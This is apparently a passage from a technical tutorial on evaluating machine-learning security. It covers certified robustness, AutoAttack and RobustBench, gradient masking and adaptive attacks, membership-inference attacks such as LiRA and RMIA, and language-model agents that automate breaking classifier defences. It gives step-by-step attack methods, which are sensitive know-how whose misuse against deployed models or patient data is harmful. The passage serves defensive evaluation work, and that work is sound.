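- The answer may be wrong. A certificate shows that the prediction is stable, so testers have to check separately that it is correct.
- Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being false, which is one in every thousand scans.
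- In everyday use, the system abstains when the vote is close. An attacker can push the vote towards a tie and force it to abstain, even within the certified radius. If a radiologist then reads the scan, the harm is a delay.

Researchers often summarise certificates as an average certified radius. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) proved in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average. For example, a model that always answers "no tuberculosis" has an unlimited radius on every healthy patient's scan, because its answer never changes. They also reached a record average on CIFAR-10 with methods that included discarding the hard training images. Certified accuracy at a stated radius is harder to inflate in these ways.

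### Bound propagation

Bound propagation certifies a network directly, without adding noise. In its simplest form, interval bound propagation, the tester replaces each pixel with the range of values the attacker could give it, such as 0.50 ± 0.03. The tester then calculates the lowest and highest values each unit in the first layer could take given those ranges, and repeats this for each later layer. If the lowest possible logit for the correct class is above the highest possible logit for every other class, no change within the budget can alter the prediction.

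The ranges can be too wide because they ignore how units vary together. Suppose two units both equal x, which can be anything from 0 to 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the method gives a range of −1 to 1. Such errors accumulate over many layers until the ranges are too wide to prove anything. Developers can train the network to keep the ranges narrow, but this limits what it can learn. CROWN-IBP, the method behind the 32.24% result, trains networks this way and also uses tighter linear bounds. Exact methods avoid these errors but are much slower. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that none had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 internal values.

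### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Most published robustness scores are upper bounds, so their quality depends on the attack. With PGD, the tester has to choose a step size and a loss, and a poor choice makes the model look better. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack to remove these choices. It runs four attacks in turn:

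1. A version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far.
2. The same search with a different loss. If someone multiplies all of a model's logits by 1,000, its decisions stay the same, but the gradient of the usual loss can round to zero and leave PGD with nothing to follow. The replacement loss divides by the gaps between logits, so their scale cancels out.
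3. FAB, a minimum-distance attack.
4. Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs and makes up to 5,000 queries per image.

Each attack runs only on the images that withstood the earlier ones, and an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Averaging the attacks' results can overstate robustness. If three attacks each succeeded on a different fifth of the images, the average robust accuracy would be 80%, but an attacker who tried all three would reduce accuracy to 40%.

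Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. For all but two, they found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10 percentage points. They recommend it as a minimum test and don't consider it the strongest possible attack. AutoAttack's second loss compares several logits and needs at least four classes, so the hospital would have to replace that loss to test a two-class tuberculosis classifier.

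RobustBench ranks published image classifiers using AutoAttack, which has full access to each model. Its L∞ budget is 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Croce and colleagues excluded models with random components, models whose gradients are zero, and models that run an optimisation for each prediction. These features can block standard attacks without making a model much more robust, a problem known as gradient masking. These exclusions also rule out randomised smoothing.

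The RobustBench leaderboard has a separate column for the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has achieved, and these results sometimes change the ranking. The model with the highest AutoAttack score on CIFAR-10, MeanSparse, has 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy. An attack adapted to MeanSparse lowered its robust accuracy to 73.10%, so it now ranks second, behind a model with 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. Another entry fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. On CIFAR-100, MeanSparse fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, below the top entry's 42.66%.

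These scores still represent a lot of progress. The CIFAR-10 model that Mądry and colleagues published with their work on PGD has a robust accuracy of 44.04%, and an ordinary network has 0.0%. The leaderboard's newest model is from 2024, so higher scores may be possible today.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Nearly all of the leading models use adversarial training, that is, training on attacks against the network itself. This usually makes the network worse on unaltered images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measured the loss for all 186 robust models on four RobustBench leaderboards by comparing their clean accuracy with that of ordinary models. The gaps below are averages in percentage points:

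| Leaderboard | Robust models | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to the best ordinary model | Gap to a similar design | Gap to the same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 98 | 53.4% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 20 | 76.4% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ | 38 | 32.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 30 | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Comparing a robust model with the best ordinary model overstates how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because part of the gap comes from the ordinary model's better network design. Comparing models of the same design is fairer, but on CIFAR-100 only 10 of the 38 models had an exact counterpart, and the figures for ordinary models come from different papers with different training methods. Even a same-design comparison may understate the loss, because some robust models had extra help, such as the 300 million additional synthetic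 images used to train the top CIFAR-10 model.

Whether a robust model is worth its lower clean accuracy depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose an ordinary model is wrong on every attacked input and all errors are equally bad. Based on the CIFAR-10 L∞ averages for similar designs, the robust model makes fewer errors overall only if attackers alter more than about 12% of inputs. For the top model on RobustBench, compared with the ordinary network listed there (94.78% clean accuracy), the break-even point is about 1.5%. Attackers probably alter a far smaller share of a hospital's inputs, but a deliberate attack can do more harm than an ordinary mistake, which would lower the break-even point.

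Robust accuracy also doesn't measure how confident the model is when it makes a mistake. If the hospital sends low-confidence scans to a radiologist, the radiologist may catch an uncertain error but won't be sent a confident one. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared many forms of adversarial training and found that several raised robust accuracy while making the model's uncertainty a worse predictor of its errors. A hospital that relies on referrals should measure the errors that remain after it has referred the uncertain scans.

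### Average-case and worst-case robustness

Robust accuracy is measured by searching for the most damaging perturbation to each input, then averaging the model's results over all inputs. (Tests with ordinary blur and noise also average over the corruptions, because nobody is choosing the worst one.) The average can be high even when one group of inputs is very vulnerable. If the hospital tests 1,000 scans, 100 of them from patients with tuberculosis, robust accuracy could be 90% even if the attack succeeded on all 100 tuberculosis scans. Reporting the score separately for each diagnosis would reveal this.

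Jung and Szyller proposed searching for weak spots with canaries, which are training examples planted to see how the model treats them later. Privacy researchers already use canaries to check whether a model has memorised particular records. To test robustness, they first trained a reference model on CIFAR-10 and picked the 500 training images, 1% of the total, that appeared easiest to push across a decision boundary. They estimated this much as one would for a linear model, subtracting the most an attacker could change the gap between the top two logits within the budget from the gap itself. They then gave each image the label of the runner-up class, so a cat might be labelled "dog", and trained a new model with adversarial training.

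The new model gave the false label to 67.40% of the canaries, or 337 images. The testers then used PGD with a budget of 8/255 to try to make the model return the true label for each of these images, and succeeded on 91.10%. A conventional attack on the same model, using ordinary test images that it classified correctly, succeeded on 36.82%. Jung and Szyller conclude that standard evaluation largely misses the failures that canaries expose.

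The two percentages don't support that conclusion very well, because they measure different things. The conventional attack turns right answers into wrong ones, whereas canary recovery corrects the model's existing errors on images that the testers chose for being near a decision boundary. A recovered canary shows that the model's wrong answer was fragile, not that an attack succeeded in the usual sense. One would expect that fragility when a model has learned to call a picture of a cat a dog.

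Their control experiment supports this reading. For each canary, they found an ordinary training image of the same class that was about as close to a boundary, and kept its label. The model assigned the runner-up class to 23.80% of these controls, and PGD recovered the true label for 99.16% of those, with smaller changes on average than the canaries needed. High recovery is therefore normal for misclassified images near a boundary, and planting false labels mainly increased the number of such images. The control experiment measured only recovery, so it doesn't show how often an attacker could make the model misclassify boundary images it normally gets right, which would be the closest comparison with the 36.82%.

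The recovery rates also make the differences between defences look larger than they are. The audit covered two variants of adversarial training as well: MART, which gives more weight to misclassified examples, and TRADES, which balances clean accuracy against robustness. The last column counts recoveries as a share of all 500 canaries:

| Defence | Conventional attack success | Canaries given the false label | Recovered, of those | Recovered, of all canaries |
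|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 36.82% | 67.40% | 91.10% | 61.4% |
| MART | 35.49% | 80.60% | 88.59% | 71.4% |
| TRADES | 38.65% | 98.00% | 64.29% | 63.0% |

TRADES looks much better than standard adversarial training by the audit's measure, but the two are almost equal when recovery is counted over all the canaries. Recovery also depends on how strongly the model has learned the false labels. In a separate experiment with standard adversarial training, showing the model each canary ten times instead of once cut the recovery rate from 65.60% to 35.88%.

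The audit's results for certified defences are easier to interpret, because a certified radius means the same thing for a canary as for any other image. With randomised smoothing, the canaries had an average radius of 0.061, compared with 0.449 for ordinary images. No attack succeeded inside a certified radius, so the guarantees held, but for images near a boundary they covered only very small perturbations.

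## How weak attacks make models look robust

Attacks often fail on vulnerable models because of gradient masking, in which something about the model makes its gradients useless for finding adversarial examples. An attacker who searches differently can still find them.

### A worked case

The linear tuberculosis model from earlier flags a scan with 95% confidence. The scan's score, the gap between the two logits, is 2.94, and a change of just over 7.5/255 per pixel flips the decision. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the model's confidence in the correct class. The gradient of this loss with respect to each pixel is −(1 − p) times the pixel's weight. Here 1 − p is 0.05, so a weight of 0.01 gives a gradient of −0.0005. Its small size doesn't affect PGD, which uses only the gradient's sign.

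Suppose someone multiplies both logits by 1,000. Every decision stays the same, and the same change to the pixels still flips this one. But the score is now 2,940, which makes 1 − p about 10⁻¹²⁷⁷. Standard 32-bit arithmetic can't represent a positive number below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the gradient to zero. PGD has no direction to follow and never moves from its starting point. Random restarts don't help, because the gradient is zero at the new starting points too. The tester would report a robust accuracy almost equal to the clean accuracy, even though the model is as easy to fool as before.

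Dividing the logits by 1,000 before computing the loss fixes this, as does using AutoAttack's second loss, which doesn't depend on the logits' scale. Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 model, where almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Rescaling the logits alone gave a much more accurate result.

Masking can also arise unintentionally. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found that some TRADES training runs produced models that looked more robust than they were. In some of these runs the problem later disappeared by itself, so the result can depend on when training stops.

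### How testers get round a blocked gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence's design can block gradients and a way around each.

Some defences include a step with no useful derivative. Suppose the hospital rounds every pixel to one of eight grey levels before classifying a scan. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero. The tester can run the real rounding in the forward pass and, in the backward pass, pretend that the rounding returns its input unchanged. This method is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Its gradient is slightly wrong, but good enough over many steps because the rounded image is close to the original.

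BPDA works less well when the step changes the image a lot. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that pretending the step does nothing works fairly well against blurring and JPEG compression, but much less well against diffusion purifiers, which use an image-generating model to clean each input. Purifiers substantially change even unattacked images. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a recommendation to compute the purifier's full gradient instead.

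Other defences add randomness, for example by resizing each scan by a random amount. A gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next, so the tester averages the gradients over many draws. This method, called expectation over transformation, is also used in physical attacks.

The remaining problem arises when a defence cleans the input with a long loop of calculations. Gradients through such a loop can shrink to nothing or grow without limit. The tester can avoid the loop by searching only among images that the cleaning step would leave unchanged.

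Randomness also makes it harder to define a successful attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomised classifier that got some unaltered images wrong 5% to 10% of the time when the same image was submitted repeatedly. If the classifier errs 5% of the time, independently on each attempt, an attacker who submits the same image 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one error. A test of a randomised model should therefore state how many attempts the attacker gets.

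### The re-evaluations of 2018 and 2020

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed to withstand white-box attacks, and none came with a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the perturbation budgets that the original papers had set. Four of the results were:

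| Defence | What blocked the gradient | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy after re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | Converting pixels to discrete codes | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations such as quilting | Non-differentiable and random steps | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | A long cleaning process | 46% | 9% |

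Adversarial training alone gave about 50% accuracy, and adversarial training with thermometer encoding gave less. The developers had trained the encoded model against a weak attack, so it never learned to resist a strong one. The two defences that didn't rely on obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy claimed for either.

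They recommended that developers test every defence with an adaptive attack, one redesigned with knowledge of that defence. By 2020 nearly all new defences came with such a test. Tramèr and colleagues then took thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, using only known techniques. This showed that developers could run an adaptive attack and still miss the weakness. Many developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without redesigning it for their own, a mistake that researchers have also made with defences against model inversion. Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result can't be used to estimate how often defences fail in general.

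One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, was designed to make gradients useless. It keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can make the output jump. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 slightly different copies of each image. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0%. It reduced the accuracy of a version that also used adversarial training from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%, far below what adversarial training achieves alone.

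Another defence tried to detect adversarial examples by adding noise and checking whether the logits changed unusually, and its developers claimed a detection rate of 71.4%. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska proposed a similar detector for medical images in 2026. This method can detect ordinary attacks because they produce images that are either unusually close to a decision boundary or classified with unusually high confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead adjusted each image until its logits matched those of a normal image from another class. This fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. When they also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none.

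### Checking whether the attack was strong enough

Several test results should be impossible if an attack is working properly. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs:

- A one-step attack such as FGSM does better than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- The attack doesn't reach 100% success with an unlimited budget.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed.
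- A larger budget doesn't increase the success rate.

The original tests of thermometer encoding showed the second sign. Adversarial examples transferred from another model lowered its accuracy to 67%, while the developers' white-box attack left it at 80%.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) turned this experience into a longer checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They recommend doubling the number of steps to confirm that the attack does no better, since an attack that is still improving has stopped too early. They also recommend trying at least one attack that needs no gradients, and comparing attacks image by image, because averages can hide a few images on which the weaker attack does better.

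The signs of a weak attack are easy to miss. Sabre, a defence accepted at a top security conference in 2024, reported about 93% accuracy with an L∞ budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any image uniformly grey. On a speech dataset, its accuracy was 83.57% without an attack and 95.68% under PGD. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, traced the results to one line of code. The developers had applied BPDA to a step that was already differentiable, which replaced a useful gradient with a worse one. Without that line, accuracy fell to 0%. The developers then released three revised versions, and Carlini defeated each with another one-line change. In the last version, PGD made the model more accurate, so he reversed the direction of the steps and accuracy fell to 4%.

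A test with no warning signs can still be wrong. For example, Tramèr and colleagues found no clear warning signs in the original evaluation of the noise-based detector. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although they don't cover every case of obfuscation. Carlini and colleagues had warned against using their own list that way.

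A better check is to run the attack on a model with known weaknesses. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) used a method that retrains a model's last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby. An attack that fails to find one is too weak. The attack from the defence's original evaluation passed this test only 60% of the time.

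Zhang and colleagues then built a stronger attack in stages. These are the results for 100 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8/255:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, built on a copy without the masking component | 32.6% |
| The same, averaged over randomness | 27.5% |
| The same, with more steps and a different loss | 11.3% |

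Attack code needs checking too. The first version of this re-evaluation contained a bug that allowed perturbations ten times larger than the budget, and one of the defence's developers found it. For the corrected PGD attack, the team saved the altered images and used a separate program to test them against the original defence.

Even a standard attack can be weak if the software is poor. *AttackBench* (2024) compares attacks on the same models with the same limit on queries. It scores each attack by how closely its results, across all perturbation sizes, match the best that any tested attack achieved. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, by Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, summarises results for 102 attacks. APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD that AutoAttack uses, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. A hospital that used the second library could conclude that its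 model was robust when the attack had failed only because of the software.

### Automated attackers

Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defence needs its own analysis. AI agents have since automated some of that analysis. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, asked language-model agents to break published defences against adversarial examples. Some were textbook-style versions written to be easy to study, and others were the messy code of real research projects:

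| Attacker | Textbook-style defences broken | Real research implementations broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

In the preprint by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), a defence counted as broken if its robust accuracy fell below half its clean accuracy. On real code, the best agent, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of 51 implementations running in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22 and broke 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow. Much of the difficulty was therefore ordinary software work. Agents have become much better at that since 2025, so current models could probably do much better than these figures.

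The attacks in the preprint cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. At that price, a hospital could order a new adaptive attack every time it changed its model, which today would require a specialist. Attackers could use the same agents, so the tedium of breaking a defence would no longer protect it. *AutoAdvExBench* concerns classifiers, but *Claudini* (2026), which studies language models, similarly suggests that agents should probe each defence instead of running attacks with fixed settings.

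An agent's failure to break a defence is weak evidence that the defence works. Suppose the best possible attack would break 90% of the real implementations in the benchmark. The ensemble broke 37% of them, so if it failed on one, the chance that this implementation was breakable would fall only from 90% to 84%. An agent has to break most defences with known weaknesses before its failures are good evidence of robustness.

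Automating a fixed test is easier, but it doesn't make the test's attacks any stronger. Eniolade gave agents a written specification for auditing clinical models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed all 18 of its runs for a total of $12. The specification's only gradient-based attack was FGSM, and some of the models had been hardened by training on FGSM examples. Carlini and colleagues warned in 2019 that using the same attack for training and testing is likely to overstate robustness. The agents carried out the audit correctly, but a model could pass it and still be easy to attack with PGD.

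### Fixed test suites or adaptive attacks

Supporters of fixed attack suites want comparable results. If every team designs its own attack, a defence may look strong because its testers gave up early, and nobody can tell whether this year's models are better than last year's. Cinà and colleagues make a related case for comparing attacks under the same conditions. Critics argue that a fixed suite contains only attacks that worked on earlier defences. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) lists the reliability of fixed suites among the field's open contradictions, because new attacks can reverse the rankings.

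Masking also weakens the argument that a standard attack makes models comparable. Under AutoAttack, the defence that Zhang and colleagues tested has a robust accuracy of 61.8%, well above the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' 2017 model. Under the adaptive attack, its accuracy is about 11%. The AutoAttack comparison is standardised, but it mostly measures how much each model obstructs AutoAttack.

An adaptive attack also becomes a fixed one when someone reuses it to test a new defence. *TARO* (2026) reports that two standard diffusion purifiers scored 0% against DiffBreak, an attack designed for such defences, while its own new purifier scored 90.1%. That is a real improvement against DiffBreak, but it doesn't show how the new purifier would perform against an attack designed specifically for it.

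Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary. A fixed suite like AutoAttack takes little effort to run, and testers can use it to reject weak models and to notice when an update has made a model worse. For a plain adversarially trained classifier, it may also be nearly as strong as the best known attack. Once a developer adds rounding, randomness, a detector or a purifier, the suite's score is weak evidence of security until someone has tried to break that particular addition. The tester should then report what they tried and how long they spent, so that others can judge how much evidence of security a failed attack provides.

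## Membership inference and how its success is measured

Weak attacks can make a model look more private or robust than it is. In membership inference, the wrong metric can be just as misleading. One simple attack guesses membership correctly 60% of the time but can't identify any member with confidence.

### The membership game

Researchers define membership inference as a game between a challenger, who trains the model, and an attacker. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, give it these steps:

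1. The challenger draws a training set from a larger population of records and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a coin. On heads they pick a record from the training set (a member), and on tails a new record from the same population (a non-member).
3. The attacker receives the record and its correct label. They can query the model and draw more records from the population.
4. The attacker guesses whether the record is a member.

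Nearly every attack scores a record and labels it a member if the score passes a threshold. With a stricter threshold, the attack identifies fewer members but also mislabels fewer non-members.

For the hospital's tuberculosis model, member and non-member scans should come from the same clinic. Otherwise an attack that only recognises the clinic's X-ray machine would look successful. The game still favours the attacker, because half the records are members and similar data is easy to get.

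### One threshold for every record

The simplest attack uses only the model's loss on a record, which tends to be lower for training examples. The attacker submits the record once, calculates the loss from the model's confidence in the correct class, and guesses "member" if the loss is below a threshold. This requires no extra models and almost no computation.

Any competent model will have a low loss on an easy record, such as a very clear scan, whether or not it trained on that record. When Carlini and colleagues ran the attack on a CIFAR-10 model with 92% test accuracy, it was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, where its guesses should be most reliable, only 48% were members. The 1% with the highest losses were all non-members. The attack can therefore rule some people out, but it can't reliably show that anyone was in the training data.

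An older attack, which Shokri and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses shadow models. The attacker trains several models on similar data. They know which records each shadow model trained on, so they can label its outputs "member" or "non-member" and train a second classifier to tell the two apart. They then apply this classifier to the target's outputs. This attack takes far more computation than the loss-threshold attack and does little better at low false-positive rates. In the tests by Carlini and colleagues, it identified 0.3% of CIFAR-10 members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while random guessing would identify 0.1%.

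### The likelihood-ratio attack

According to *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024), adapting the threshold to each record greatly improves membership inference. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced, does this by estimating how models treat one particular record with and without training on it:

1. Train many shadow models on random samples of similar data. Half of the samples include the record (IN models) and half leave it out (OUT models).
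2. Take each model's confidence p in the record's correct class and convert it to φ = log(p / (1 − p)). Confidences bunch up near 0 and 1, whereas φ roughly follows a normal distribution.
3. Fit one normal distribution to the IN values, with mean μ_in and variance σ²_in, and another to the OUT values.
4. Query the target model and compute its value, φ_obs.
5. Compute the test statistic and guess "member" if it is above a threshold:

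Λ = N(φ_obs; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ_obs; μ_out, σ²_out)

N is the height of the normal curve at φ_obs, so Λ is how many times more likely the observed value is if the model was trained on the record than if it was not. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a test that uses the true likelihood ratio identifies as many members as any test can at the same false-positive rate. LiRA only approximates that ratio, because it reduces the model to one number and assumes that number is normally distributed.

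Suppose the attacker has two scans, and every distribution has a standard deviation of 1:

| | Unusual scan | Easy scan |
|---|---|---|
| Mean φ of IN models | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Mean φ of OUT models | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Target model's φ | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Target model's confidence | 98.2% | 99.8% |
| Λ | 90 | 1.02 |

The loss-threshold attack would rate the easy scan as more likely to be a member. LiRA gives strong evidence that the unusual scan is a member, but almost none about whether the easy one is.

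Carlini and colleagues built the attack in stages to measure what each part added. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the loss-threshold attack identified 0.0% of CIFAR-10 members. Using a separate threshold for each record raised this to 1.7%, and converting to φ and fitting normal curves raised it to 5.6%. Querying flipped and shifted copies of each image, which the model may also have seen in training, raised it to 8.4%.

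This online version of LiRA needs models trained on the record being tested. An attacker with many targets can reuse the same shadow models for all of them by training each on a random half of a large pool, so that every record is in about half of the models. An offline version requires less computation and uses only OUT models, which the attacker can train in advance. It measures how unlikely the target model's confidence would be for a non-member. In the example, an OUT model has a 0.13% chance of reaching φ = 4.0 on the unusual scan and a 42% chance of reaching φ = 6.2 on the easy scan.

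### RMIA, for attackers with few reference models

LiRA works poorly with only a handful of shadow models, because the attacker can't fit the normal curves well. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, designed RMIA for this case. It compares the record with many other records as well as with other models, which they call reference models:

1. Divide the target model's confidence in the record's correct class by the average confidence of the reference models.
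2. Compute the same ratio for a few thousand other records from the population.
3. Count the share of these records whose ratio is lower than the target record's, by at least a factor γ (1 or slightly more).
4. Guess "member" if this share is at least β.

If the hospital's model gives a scan's correct label 95% confidence and the reference models average 60%, the ratio is 1.58. The attacker then checks how many other scans have a ratio that high. With γ = 1, the expected false-positive rate is 1 − β, so β = 0.999 gives about 0.1%. In the offline version, no reference model has trained on the scan, so the attacker scales up the reference models' average confidence.

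With one reference model and a false-positive rate of 0.01%, RMIA identified 1.19% of members on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.48% for offline LiRA. With 254 models, online RMIA identified 4.31% and online LiRA 3.39%. Zarifzadeh and colleagues also ran the original LiRA code and got much weaker results for offline LiRA than its developers had reported.

Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026) found a different ranking in *ImpMIA*. They gave both attacks 256 reference models and full knowledge of how the target was trained. On CIFAR-10, LiRA identified 5.28% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, and RMIA's better version identified 3.47%. On CIFAR-100, RMIA was slightly ahead, at 25.98% against 24.26%. They also found RMIA very sensitive to small differences in training, such as the learning-rate schedule. A tester who can train many reference models should run both attacks on them, since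 training the models takes most of the computation.

### Attacks that see only the label

Some systems return only a label, such as "tuberculosis" or "no tuberculosis". The crudest attack on such a system guesses "member" whenever the label is correct. If the model has 100% accuracy on its training data and 92% on new data, this attack is right about every member and about the 8% of non-members the model misclassifies. With equal numbers of members and non-members, it is right 54% of the time overall, but it wrongly identifies 92% of non-members as members.

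A better attack estimates how far the record lies from the decision boundary. Training tends to push the boundary away from the training examples, so members usually need a larger perturbation before the label changes. The attacker searches for an adversarial example with a label-only method, such as the Boundary Attack, and guesses "member" if the smallest change that alters the label is large. The search can take many queries, although Golbari and colleagues cite two attacks from 2024 that need only one per record.

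Label-only attacks can match the average accuracy of shadow-model attacks, but Carlini and colleagues left open whether they work at low false-positive rates. These attacks may fail there because records that are easy to classify lie far from the decision boundary even if the model never trained on them. A single distance threshold therefore has the same weakness as a single loss threshold.

### What each attack costs

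All of these attacks require the record itself and its correct label. They differ in what else they need:

| Attack | Output it uses | Extra models | Queries per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | Confidence | None | 1 |
| Shadow-model classifier | Confidence | One or more | 1 |
| LiRA, online | Confidence | Usually 64 to 256, half of which include the record | 1 to 18 |
| LiRA, offline | Confidence | Usually dozens or more, ready in advance | 1 to 18 |
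| RMIA, offline | Confidence | One or more, ready in advance | 1 to 18, plus queries for the comparison records |
| Distance to the boundary | Label | None | Often hundreds |

In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) rate the computational demands of any attack with two or more extra models as high, because training each one can take as much work as training the target. These demands do little to protect a small classifier. Carlini and colleagues could train a CIFAR-10 model in six minutes, so training 256 of them would take about 26 hours.

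### Why a model that barely overfits can expose some records

The usual measure of overfitting, the gap between training and test accuracy, is an average, so it can be small even when an attacker can identify some of the training records. Suppose the hospital trains its model on 1,000 scans. For 990 of them, the model gives the same answer whether or not it trained on the scan. The other ten are unusual, perhaps because of a rare deformity or a wrong label, and the model predicts their labels correctly only if it trained on them. If new patients' scans include the same share of unusual cases, training accuracy will be only 1 percentage point above test accuracy. But an attacker who knows how other models treat those ten scans could identify all ten as members.

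Carlini and colleagues tested this by adding 1,000 unusual images to the 50,000 in the CIFAR-10 training set. For each image, they measured the distance between the IN and OUT distributions as |μ_in − μ_out| / (σ_in + σ_out). This distance was close to zero for ordinary CIFAR-10 images, higher for images of the same ten classes from another collection, and higher still for CIFAR-100 images with random labels. It was highest for CIFAR-10 images with random labels, since a model would be unlikely to classify a particular frog as a truck unless it had memorised that image.

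Accuracy also does not show how confident a model is. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, trained a CIFAR-10 model that classified 99.94% of its training images and 93.63% of new images correctly. The gap in accuracy was only about 6 points, but the average loss was 71 times higher on the new images. Across their models, this loss ratio was a good predictor of LiRA's success. A hospital can compute it in minutes without running an attack, but as an average it could miss the ten oddities.

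Which records an attack flags also depends partly on chance. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times with different random seeds. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, LiRA flagged 4,833 images in at least one run, but only 367 in all 12. The ranking of images from most to least vulnerable was more stable. A hospital that wants to find its most exposed patients should therefore use the ranking, preferably from several runs, rather than the records flagged in a single run.

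### Why average scores mislead

Carlini and colleagues describe two hypothetical attacks. One is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random about everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time about each person. Both are 50.05% accurate overall, but only the first gives the attacker any answers they can trust.

The area under the curve (AUC) has the same problem. It averages the true-positive rate over all false-positive rates, and more than half of a typical AUC comes from false-positive rates above 50%, where the attack wrongly flags most non-members as members. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommended reporting the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or less, and this has become the usual measure. It shows what share of members an attacker can identify while wrongly flagging at most one non-member in 1,000.

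ImpMIA, the attack that Golbari and colleagues developed, shows how much an average can conceal. It is a white-box attack that trains no reference models. In theory, training drives some networks towards parameters that are a weighted sum of gradients, one from each training example. The attacker computes a gradient for every candidate record, finds the weights that best reproduce the model's parameters, and treats records with large weights as members. The team compared ImpMIA with a simpler white-box attack that looks for records with small loss gradients:

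| Attack on a CIFAR-10 model | AUC | True-positive rate at a 0.01% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 0.81 | 0.11% |
| ImpMIA | 0.81 | 2.76% |

The pool contained 25,000 members and 55,000 non-members, so at this false-positive rate an attack mislabels about five non-members as members. At that rate, ImpMIA correctly identifies about 690 members and the simpler attack about 28.

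Part of the shared AUC has little to do with membership, because most of the non-members came from other image collections and the model was less confident about them. When all the images came from CIFAR-10, the AUC of the gradient-size attack fell to 0.61. In that test, the attacker also knew how the target was trained, and LiRA identified 5.28% of members while ImpMIA identified 1.48%. ImpMIA's advantage is therefore limited to attackers who have the model's parameters and a pool containing much of the training data, but don't know the training set-up.

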